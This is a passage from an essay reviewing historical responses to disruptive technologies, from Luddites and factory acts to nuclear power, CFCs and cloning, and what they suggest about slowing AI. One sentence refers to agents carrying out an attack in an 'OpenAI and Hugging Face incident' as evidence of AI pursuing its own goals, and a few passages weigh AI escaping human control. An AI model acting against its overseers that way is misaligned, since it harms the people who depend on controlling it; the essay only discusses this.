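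The power loom can't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, however. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and most of the fall had happened by then. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose by about 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as pay fell, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline. Power looms then prevented a recovery, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

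Weavers lost more than wages, a point Acemoglu and Johnson take from E. P. Thompson, the historian who wrote *The Making of the English Working Class*. Families who had worked together at home, talking or singing over the looms and choosing when to eat, had to keep the hours and pace set by the owner once they moved to the mill. The state let employers agree not to hire one another's workers, while the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Many weavers stayed at their looms on starvation pay even though factories paid more, partly because there were too few factory jobs but also, many historians think, because they hated the idea of the mill so much.

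Acemoglu and Johnson think two changes ended the bad years. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work in design, repair and offices, slowly from the 1830s and widely after about 1850. Workers also gained the vote and the right to bargain through unions. The first change fits the dates better, because wages began to rise around 1840 and most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. The political changes probably did more to improve hours and conditions than to start the rise in pay.

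### Breaking the machines

Workers did try to stop the machines, but mechanisation continued. From 1811 to 1816 the Luddites smashed knitting frames in the Midlands, cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent some 12,000 troops, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

The rural riots of 1830 to 1832 were larger, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Labourers burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters in the name of another mythical leader, Captain Swing. In the second half of 1830 alone they attacked 514 threshing machines, which separate grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

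Some historians think fear of machines had little to do with the riots, and blame a bad harvest, Irish immigration and the poor-relief system. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this view on 9,674 parishes. They searched almost 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for farm sales and manufacturers' notices that mentioned a threshing machine, added machines from official farming surveys, and compared the machines' locations with a record of the riots. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a known machine and 13.6% in the rest.

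That gap could arise without machines causing riots, for example if farmers avoided buying them where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore used only the differences in machine numbers that came from soil. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on England's heavy clay, so parishes with more clay tended to have fewer machines. Clay had no link with unrest before 1830. They estimate that each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, while a simple comparison of parishes gives about 0.4.

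The larger number is hard to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Most of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of those. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large. A shock peculiar to 1830 that hit wheat-growing parishes hardest, such as the bad harvest, could also explain some of the gap. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that the machines were incidental.

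The link between machines and riots was also only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half, presumably because people there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. But the rioters may have got some of what they wanted. In a policy brief, Caprettini and Voth (2018) report that farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided installing new machines of any kind, and that people patented less the closer they lived to the unrest. An early version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, says the slowdown lasted decades. The main text of the published article omits this result, so it deserves less weight than the rest.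 If it holds, violence slowed technology, but only locally, while the rest of England mechanised.

### Steering the factory

Parliament did more for factory workers by allowing the machines and regulating how owners used them. An act of 1802 limited the hours of pauper apprentices in cotton mills, but nobody enforced it properly. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week, and created posts for four inspectors to cover the whole country. In 1844 Parliament required owners to fence off dangerous machinery, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Many men's hours fell too, because a mill could hardly run without the women and teenagers.

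Britain's cotton industry kept growing despite predictions that shorter working hours would ruin it. The economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that mill owners made all their profit in the last hour of the working day, so cutting that hour would destroy the industry. Britain imported about 300 million lb of raw cotton a year in the early 1830s and more than a billion by 1860.

The acts are good evidence that a society can change the terms on which it lives with a technology while the technology keeps spreading. But the change was slow. The first inspectors came 31 years after the first law, a delay about as long as the worst of Allen's pause. The acts also worked on harms that inspectors could see by walking into a factory, and the factories changed little between visits.

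### Why electricity took forty years

Parliament had those decades because the technology spread slowly. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. Crafts estimates that between 1800 and 1830 steam added only 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker, and that its effect peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and engineers took a long time to learn to build better ones.

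Electricity is the more instructive case, because it worked well from early on and still took decades to raise factory productivity much. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They passed half around 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the decade after that. The economic historian Paul David, who made the case famous in 1990, traced the delay to factories built for steam. In these, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners crowded the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved some coal but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor.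 Owners could then lay out a factory on one floor in the order of the work, but that required new buildings, new managers and workers with new skills, and few owners would scrap a working factory to get them.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same path. They call AI "normal" because they think it will remain a tool that people control and that its effects will arrive over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI will matter little, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

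They reach this conclusion by separating stages that people usually treat as one. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. People and organisations then have to adopt those products. In his slides, Narayanan divides adoption into early use by individuals and later adaptation, when ways of working change around the technology. News about AI mostly covers the invention of methods, but the economic effects depend on adaptation, and each stage moves at its own speed.

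Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something different slows each stage. People adopt AI slowly where mistakes can kill, and they are right to. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of cases. Elsewhere, firms need time to reorganise, as factory owners did. Product developers have to learn from real use, which is why self-driving cars took so long after the first good demonstrations. Test scores are a poor measure of usefulness, because lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions. At the time, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

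They are just as sceptical that machines will escape human control. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because the power to change the world matters more than intelligence in the abstract, and people decide how much of that power to give machines. They expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue against drastic intervention. To keep dangerous AI from spreading, a government must restrict who can build it, which leaves the technology with a few companies. A flaw in one of their models would then affect everybody at once, and fewer outsiders could study the models or build defences with them. The restrictions would also need ever tighter policing as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the AI, such as better software security and screening of orders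 for dangerous DNA. They also want governments to collect far more information about how people use AI and what goes wrong.

As the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises the argument, drastic measures will make things worse *if* AI turns out to be normal. Someone who thinks this is 70% likely still has to decide what to do about the other 30%. The case for resilience is stronger, because better software security is worth having whether or not AI is normal.

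### When the machine does the thinking

The same critic grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer the truth about the labour market of 2035, but thinks their question is too narrow. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, there are two reasons to think AI might not be the same kind of thing as electricity.

Earlier machines left people with other work to do. Spinners became weavers, and the weavers' grandchildren became railway clerks. Acemoglu and Johnson hope this can continue, and want companies to build AI that creates new tasks for people. But people got the new tasks of the nineteenth century because no machine could read a timetable or settle a complaint. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, creating more tasks no longer guarantees more jobs. Ricardo described the extreme case in a letter, where machines did all the work, but he never expected to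 see it happen.

The second reason is speed. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The total amount of thinking AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast, because companies keep adding chips and finding ways to get more out of each one. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI's share of research is small. Once AI's share rivals the human share, total effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate, and progress speeds up enormously even if new ideas become much harder to find.

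To convey what this would be like, they compress the twentieth century into a decade. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, those six and a half years would shrink to eight months. The 31 years between the first factory law and the first inspectors would shrink to about three, but Parliament would still debate at its usual speed.

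Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a lack of thinking is seldom what slows progress. A drug trial takes years because patients take years to get better or worse, and more ideas will not shorten it. This argument is strong for medicine and construction but much weaker for software, where an agent can write and test a change within minutes. AI is itself software, although training it takes scarce chips, so AI research could speed up well before the rest of the economy does.

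AI might also spread faster than electricity because it is delivered over the existing internet and can do part of the adapting itself, for instance by rewriting a company's old programs. Mill owners switching from steam to electricity had to find an electrician and an architect. Lags were already shortening, since steam took nearly a century to reach its full effect and electricity about forty years. But AI cannot change a hospital's legal liability or make patients trust it, and those were among the slowest parts of the process.

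### The predictions of 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about jobs has held up so far. American unemployment was still low in June 2026, and nothing like the weavers' collapse had shown up across the economy. Their forecast covers decades, so a year or two of evidence can't confirm it, though it could have refuted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have done worse on software. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was wrong about the date, even at his own company, where the figure was just over 80% in June 2026, but he was far closer than anyone who expected the change to take decades. Programmers adopted AI quickly for reasons that fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory fairly well: their work is already digital, and a mistake usually does little harm. But the first industry to change was the one that makes AI, which fits the theory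 badly. Amodei says progress in that industry has sped up as a result, which is the first step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. Most of the years that would test their forecast of a century's progress in a decade are still ahead.

Interest in the idea of AI as normal technology surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, since their thesis had never depended on one model being weak. By the same reasoning, the far stronger models of 2026 don't refute their account of adoption, but they do cast doubt on their account of control. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated AI that pursues its own goals as largely speculative, which is harder to maintain after the agents' attack in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The attack did little damage, so they could fairly say that ordinary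 defences held.

### Pope Leo's appeal to 1891

Pope Leo XIV is the best-known person to connect AI with industrialisation. Soon after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that the Church must respond to "another industrial revolution" (Global Sisters Report). His model is Leo XIII, who wrote the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also insisted that employers owed workers a living wage and that workers had the right to organise. Leo XIV has appealed to that letter repeatedly since choosing his name (Fortune, 2026). He published his own encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026, and devoted almost half of it to the Church's social teaching from 1891 onwards.

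Leo XIV denies that AI thinks in any full sense. In excerpts in The Tablet's *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'*, he writes that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what work or friendship mean. These limits matter a great deal to his view of what people are for but less to people's wages, because a machine can replace a clerk without knowing what work means.

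He also writes that prudence may sometimes require "a slower pace in adopting AI", because technology grows faster than the norms and institutions that should govern it. The same happened in industrialising Britain, where the law lagged decades behind the factories. In a passage that The Catholic Herald (2026) quotes, he says that making AI more moral will not be enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral, and calls for politics "capable of slowing things down".

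Leo's sentence about pace concerns adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow and think people can control, so they could accept most of it. Slower adoption would do little about the danger that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse, because a hospital that waits five years to buy an AI system does not slow down a laboratory that is using AI to build the next one. Leo's appeal for slower politics could apply to that laboratory, but he sets no date or condition, so it is not a call for a pause. He has at least written early, whereas *Rerum Novarum* came out some fifty years after British wages had begun to catch up.

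## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or withdrawn

Britain never paused its factories, so evidence on whether a pause can work has to come from other technologies. Governments, scientists and protesters have held back a fair number of them, in very different ways. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever cloned a human being. The United States built far fewer nuclear reactors than it planned, and then hardly any for decades. The world gave up CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, after using them every day. A permanent ban on superintelligence would resemble the treatment of cloning, a pause the gap in American reactor building, and a reversal of AI the end of CFCs. Success with one of these kinds of restraint is poor evidence about the others.

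### How the surveys chose their cases

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a long list of technologies that seemed promising or even inevitable at the time but were delayed, dropped or never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", and a Soviet committee blocked an early internet. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people expected at the time, and better than one would predict from the interests of the states involved.

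His examples range very widely. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These delays provide little evidence about restraint, because nobody had decided to hold the technologies back.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held off because of harms to other people. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. By October 2023, the group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had only three finished investigations: nuclear power, geoengineering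 and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa found that social norms can outweigh very large gains, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they lean towards refusing. Korzekwa's main doubt was whether anyone had really been tempted. An earlier covid vaccine, for example, would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more from it.

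Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, wrote AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* in reply to people such as Scott Alexander and Matthew Barnett, who expected a long halt to AI to end in ruin or a police state. He argues that regulation has often stifled one field for about 50 years while the rest of society carried on as before. He also doubts that banned research simply moves abroad, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which are hard to recreate elsewhere. Copying an existing invention is much easier, so he thinks governments can prevent inventions more easily than they can stop them spreading.

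Vermeer (2024), writing for the think tank RAND, started from the AI debate instead. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which Vermeer chose because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways and because the four differ usefully from one another. The internet is hardly a case of restraint. Vermeer concludes that controls last when the people involved agree on the dangers, and that physical things are far easier to control than knowledge or software. He thinks a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks it is meant to address.

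### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. By 1983, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, which made up nearly 45% of all the capacity they had ordered, according to the trade magazine POWER. Nobody started building a new reactor in the country between 1977 and 2013.

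In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger mostly blames regulation for holding back nuclear power in the United States. Protesters defeated individual projects, starting with one at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, but they never won a national ban, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept tightening its rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger isn't sure whether activists planned this or whether the NRC had no incentive to care whether reactors were built.

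He also estimates what the country gave up. Under better rules, he thinks, nuclear power could have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so switching that much from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths through cleaner air. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to nothing and about 2,000 deaths would be prevented. Utilities gave up little money because they could build gas plants, and they would not have earned anything from the lives saved.

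Other researchers doubt that safety rules explain most of the cost. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American data. Costs more than doubled each time national nuclear capacity doubled, and they rose even among plants of the same design. For one standard design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision. A government cost database lists new safety rules among the causes of those indirect costs, along with constant redesign, poor planning and low morale. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body that might be expected to blame the regulators, cites cheap gas and construction delays in *Nuclear Power in the USA*. It seems that regulation and protest crippled a technology that was already struggling commercially.

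The American slowdown did not bind anyone else. France went on to get 70% of its electricity from reactors. Over the past two decades China's nuclear output has risen by almost 800% from a very low base while American output has stayed flat, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

The slowdown may now be ending. In September 2026, as utilities and technology companies raced to find more electricity, the NRC approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, in Tennessee (Rowe, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*, 2026). In November it issued its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor project, approving four more small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear generation within 25 years,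 and *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) links the revival to AI's demand for power. Americans held back on reactors while they had little need for the extra electricity, so the case is weaker evidence for restraint under pressure.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and expanded plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most sprays in 1978. Manufacturers, led by DuPont, resisted wider controls until scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production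 by 1996, and poorer ones did so by 2010 with money from a shared fund.

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the clearest success among these cases, and the companies that made them had substitutes to sell. These included hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those back too. The ozone layer is slowly healing. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). Weather also affects ozone loss, so a single year is weak evidence of recovery. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the hole, found a greater loss in 2026 and attributed it to the weather.

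Scientists can detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Detection depends on keeping the instruments running, however, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO is warning that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing.

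### Biological weapons

Several armies developed germ weapons in the first half of the twentieth century. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and germs seemed to have little military value. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it provided no inspectors.

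The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but could prove little, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

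Heninger still counts biological weapons as a partial success, since the taboo is strong and no country openly has a programme. But one of the treaty's main sponsors broke it for almost two decades, so what countries say openly is weak evidence of what they are doing. The treaty's failure to restrain the party that mattered most also weakens the case for using it as a model for AI.

### Human cloning and gene editing

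Genetics offers a better precedent for a short pause. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this could create microbes that cause cancer. Leading researchers stopped certain experiments and asked everyone else to do the same. According to Vermeer, laboratories everywhere complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume with restrictions. The pause was brief, and the researchers knew what they had to settle before it could end.

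Technologies for human reproduction proved harder to regulate. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, but governments disagreed over the ethics and could not agree on a binding treaty. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since. Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Researchers had a precise editing tool, CRISPR, by 2013, and prominent scientists soon called for a moratorium on using it for heritable edits. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

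Other researchers knew about He's project and did not stop it, and it became public largely because he wanted credit. A more discreet scientist might have escaped notice for years. Restraint on heritable gene editing and human cloning has mostly held, but few people have challenged it. Most couples who carry an inherited disease can avoid passing it on by screening embryos, and hardly anybody has a practical reason to clone a child. Barnett and colleagues plausibly argue that cloning would take a very long time to give any country an advantage.

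### Geoengineering trials

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect sunlight. In his geoengineering study for AI Impacts' series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. One large country could pay for it alone and might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year.

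For decades climate scientists avoided writing about solar geoengineering, partly because they feared it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. They published one or two papers a year until 2006, when the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor trials remained very difficult. A British team cancelled one in 2012 after a dispute over a patent application and objections from campaigners. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight over Sweden after protests from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles.

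Korzekwa notes that opponents resist experiments because nobody has shown that the technique is safe, which nobody can do without experiments. This deadlock has begun to ease. In 2022 an American start-up released a few grams of sulphur from balloons in Mexico, and in 2025 a British government agency set aside money for small outdoor trials. Even so, a handful of scientists and campaigners held back a technology of potentially enormous value without any law against it, while the field was tiny and depended on public money.

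### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, which Allan Dafoe described as a case of a skill dying out. Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* did much to make the story famous. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, local smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in the early 1600s and then restricted who could make guns.

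Perrin's title overstates the change, however. The historian David Howell has shown that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer and officials treated them as farm tools. The shoguns and regional lords also kept guns. Japan had gun control and very few battles, so nobody had much reason to improve the weapons. This fits Dafoe's theory about rivalry rather well but is a poor example of a society renouncing something useful.

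### The cases compared

| Technology | Kind of restraint | Who wanted it | Who stopped it | How long it lasted | Substitute | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Delay | Utilities, federal planners | Regulators, protesters, high costs | No new starts from 1977 to 2013 | Coal and gas | Yes, reactors are hard to hide |
| CFCs | Withdrawal from wide use | Chemical firms and their customers | Governments, by treaty | From 1987, still in force | Other chemicals | Yes, in air samples, after a few years |
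| Biological weapons | Withdrawal from arsenals | Armed forces | Governments, by treaty | From 1972, with a Soviet breach of almost 20 years | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely |
| Human cloning | Never done | Very few people | Scientists, national laws | Since the late 1990s | Other fertility treatment | Not easily |
| Heritable gene editing | Delay | A few scientists and would-be parents | Scientists, national laws | About five years before the known breach | Embryo screening, in most cases | Not easily |
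| Geoengineering | Delay | Some scientists; many countries would gain | Other scientists, campaigners | Research taboo until 2006; trials rare since | Cutting emissions, at higher cost | Yes for large-scale use, not for small trials |
| Guns in Japan | Control of makers and owners | Lords, farmers | The shoguns | About 250 years | Little need for one in peacetime | Partly |

Of these, only CFCs were in everyday use across the world before people gave them up. Other withdrawals also seem to have depended on substitutes. Drivers gave up leaded petrol because refiners could make unleaded, and builders gave up asbestos because they could insulate with something else. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italy closed its four reactors by 1990 and bought electricity or generated it in other ways. Japan switched off all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has since restarted some of them.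 Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010 and shut the last of them in 2023. In AI Impacts' nuclear study, Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the German plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. So societies will sometimes accept a worse substitute, but they still want one.

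None of the surveys contains a clear case of a society giving up a widely used technology that had no substitute. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, but it had only a few and had never used them in war. Ming China stopped its great ocean voyages in the 1400s, which Heninger lists but is unsure whether to count as a technology. In both cases a government ended its own programme, which is a much smaller task than taking a tool away from millions of people who rely on it.

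### What nobody can count

The surveys cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Maas and AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had held back, and nobody has a matching list of all the attempts that failed.

Maas worries about the opposite error, that people's view of history makes them too pessimistic about restraint. People remember the weapons that armies built, but a cancelled project may get only a footnote or leave no public record. When historians find one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have.

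He may be right, but often the project really was poor. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and they offered little that ordinary bombers didn't. American reactors raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since restraint can't account for whatever part of their decline was caused by gas prices and bad management. A fair test needs a technology that worked well, was badly wanted by somebody and had no good alternative. Few of the cases meet these conditions. Geoengineering may come closest, though nobody has shown that it works as hoped.

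Nuclear weapons provide the closest thing to a proper count of how often states held back. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and Vermeer counts ten states that acquired the bomb. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have it by the 1970s. Many of the states that held back were allies of a nuclear power, which gave them a kind of substitute for their own weapons. Restraint succeeded in most of these states, but the bomb still exists. This record may be less reassuring about AI because, as Korzekwa points out, a single powerful system might endanger everyone, even if few countries had one.

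### Which cases AI resembles

Like reactors, frontier models depend on large, traceable equipment from a few suppliers, which gives governments something physical to control. However, a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas an inspector can tell a reactor from a warehouse.

Once an AI model exists, it is more like encryption software, because its files are just as easy to copy. From the 1970s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Vermeer thinks this probably slowed its spread, but determined users, who worried the government most, got it anyway. Industry came to need encryption for banking and shopping and opposed the controls, and the government had dropped most of them by about 2000. The rules had also encouraged weakened versions of encryption, which left security holes that researchers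 were still finding in 2023. The companies that want to sell AI are far larger than the software firms of the 1990s.

AI researchers have often warned about the dangers of their own work, as geneticists did before Asilomar. But the geneticists were a small group facing a narrow technical question, and they largely agreed on the danger. AI researchers disagree about how serious the risk is, and many have careers and fortunes that depend on the work. Maas adds that governments found it easier to drop projects that had one owner, a distant and uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. AI has several owners, who sell products at every stage of its development. Heninger's 2023 argument that politicians had only the companies' word for AI's value is much weaker now.

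Accidents have often led governments to act when arguments had not. Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation there. An AI accident might have a similar effect if it were serious enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from.

History offers better precedents for delaying a technology that nobody yet depends on than for reversing one already in use, and supporters of a pause on more capable models want only a delay. The largest gap in their case is the lack of a substitute. Chemical firms dropped CFCs once they could sell something else, so a halt to superintelligence would be much easier to sustain if narrower AI tools could earn nearly as much. If Barnett and colleagues are right about which kind of AI will win, AI companies would be giving up the more valuable product.

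## When a society should stop or slow a technology

History shows when people managed to hold a technology back, but not whether they were right to. Ending the use of CFCs almost certainly saved lives, while the American move away from nuclear reactors probably led to some deaths. Writers have argued since at least the 1870s about when restraint is justified, and in the past few years economists have tried to calculate when it is.

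### Butler, Illich, Jonas and Joy

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a remote country whose people once destroyed every kind of machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a professor persuaded them that machines were evolving far faster than any living thing. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than the machines of his own day. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), quotes this passage. The professor expects people to come to depend on machines, without any uprising, until the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

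*Erewhon* is a satire, and Butler answers the professor who wants machines destroyed with a rival writer who regards them as extra limbs people have made for themselves. The professor's reasoning has held up better than his proposal to destroy machines. He is right that the best time to stop a technology may come before anyone can prove it dangerous. But rapid change alone doesn't show where a technology is heading, and his argument would have applied equally to the telephone, invented four years after the book came out.

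In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich argued that a tool helps people up to some threshold and then begins to defeat its own purpose. Cars were his best-known example. He calculated that a typical American man spent about 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles in that time, at under five miles an hour. Meanwhile, cities had spread out so far that people without cars could hardly get around. Illich wanted citizens to limit such tools, including by capping the speed of transport at about that of a bicycle.

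An AI version might be job applicants sending hundreds of AI-written letters to employers who use AI to discard them, so that both sides have more powerful tools but neither is better off. The threshold is hard to find. People kept buying cars, and Illich's calculation omits what they gained by reaching places they could not have walked to.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that traditional ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human actions seldom affected anyone else. Modern technology can determine whether future generations exist at all, and they cannot object. Jonas concluded that nobody may risk humanity's survival, and that when forecasts conflict, governments should give more weight to the gloomy one. He allowed an exception for a leader who risks everything to prevent a still greater disaster, but not for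 one who only wants to make life better. Much of the argument about AI is over whether this exception applies, because some people see AI as a rescue and others see it as an improvement. Jonas's rule about forecasts does not always settle the question either, since people can also make gloomy forecasts about doing without a technology.

In a 2000 magazine article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", which meant abandoning certain lines of research altogether. He picked out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and small groups could misuse them with little more than knowledge, whereas an atomic bomb takes rare materials and a large factory. One of his precedents was America's decision to give up biological weapons. The Soviet programme that followed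 makes that precedent look less encouraging. Joy admitted that checking whether anyone was pursuing forbidden knowledge would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

### What delay costs, and who gains from it

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a six-month delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths. This is an upper limit, since researchers would still have to test cures and get them to patients. But even a small fraction of 31 million would be very many deaths, and campaigners for a pause seldom count them.

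The mere prospect of rules can also slow useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when more companies faced possible liability for faulty ones.

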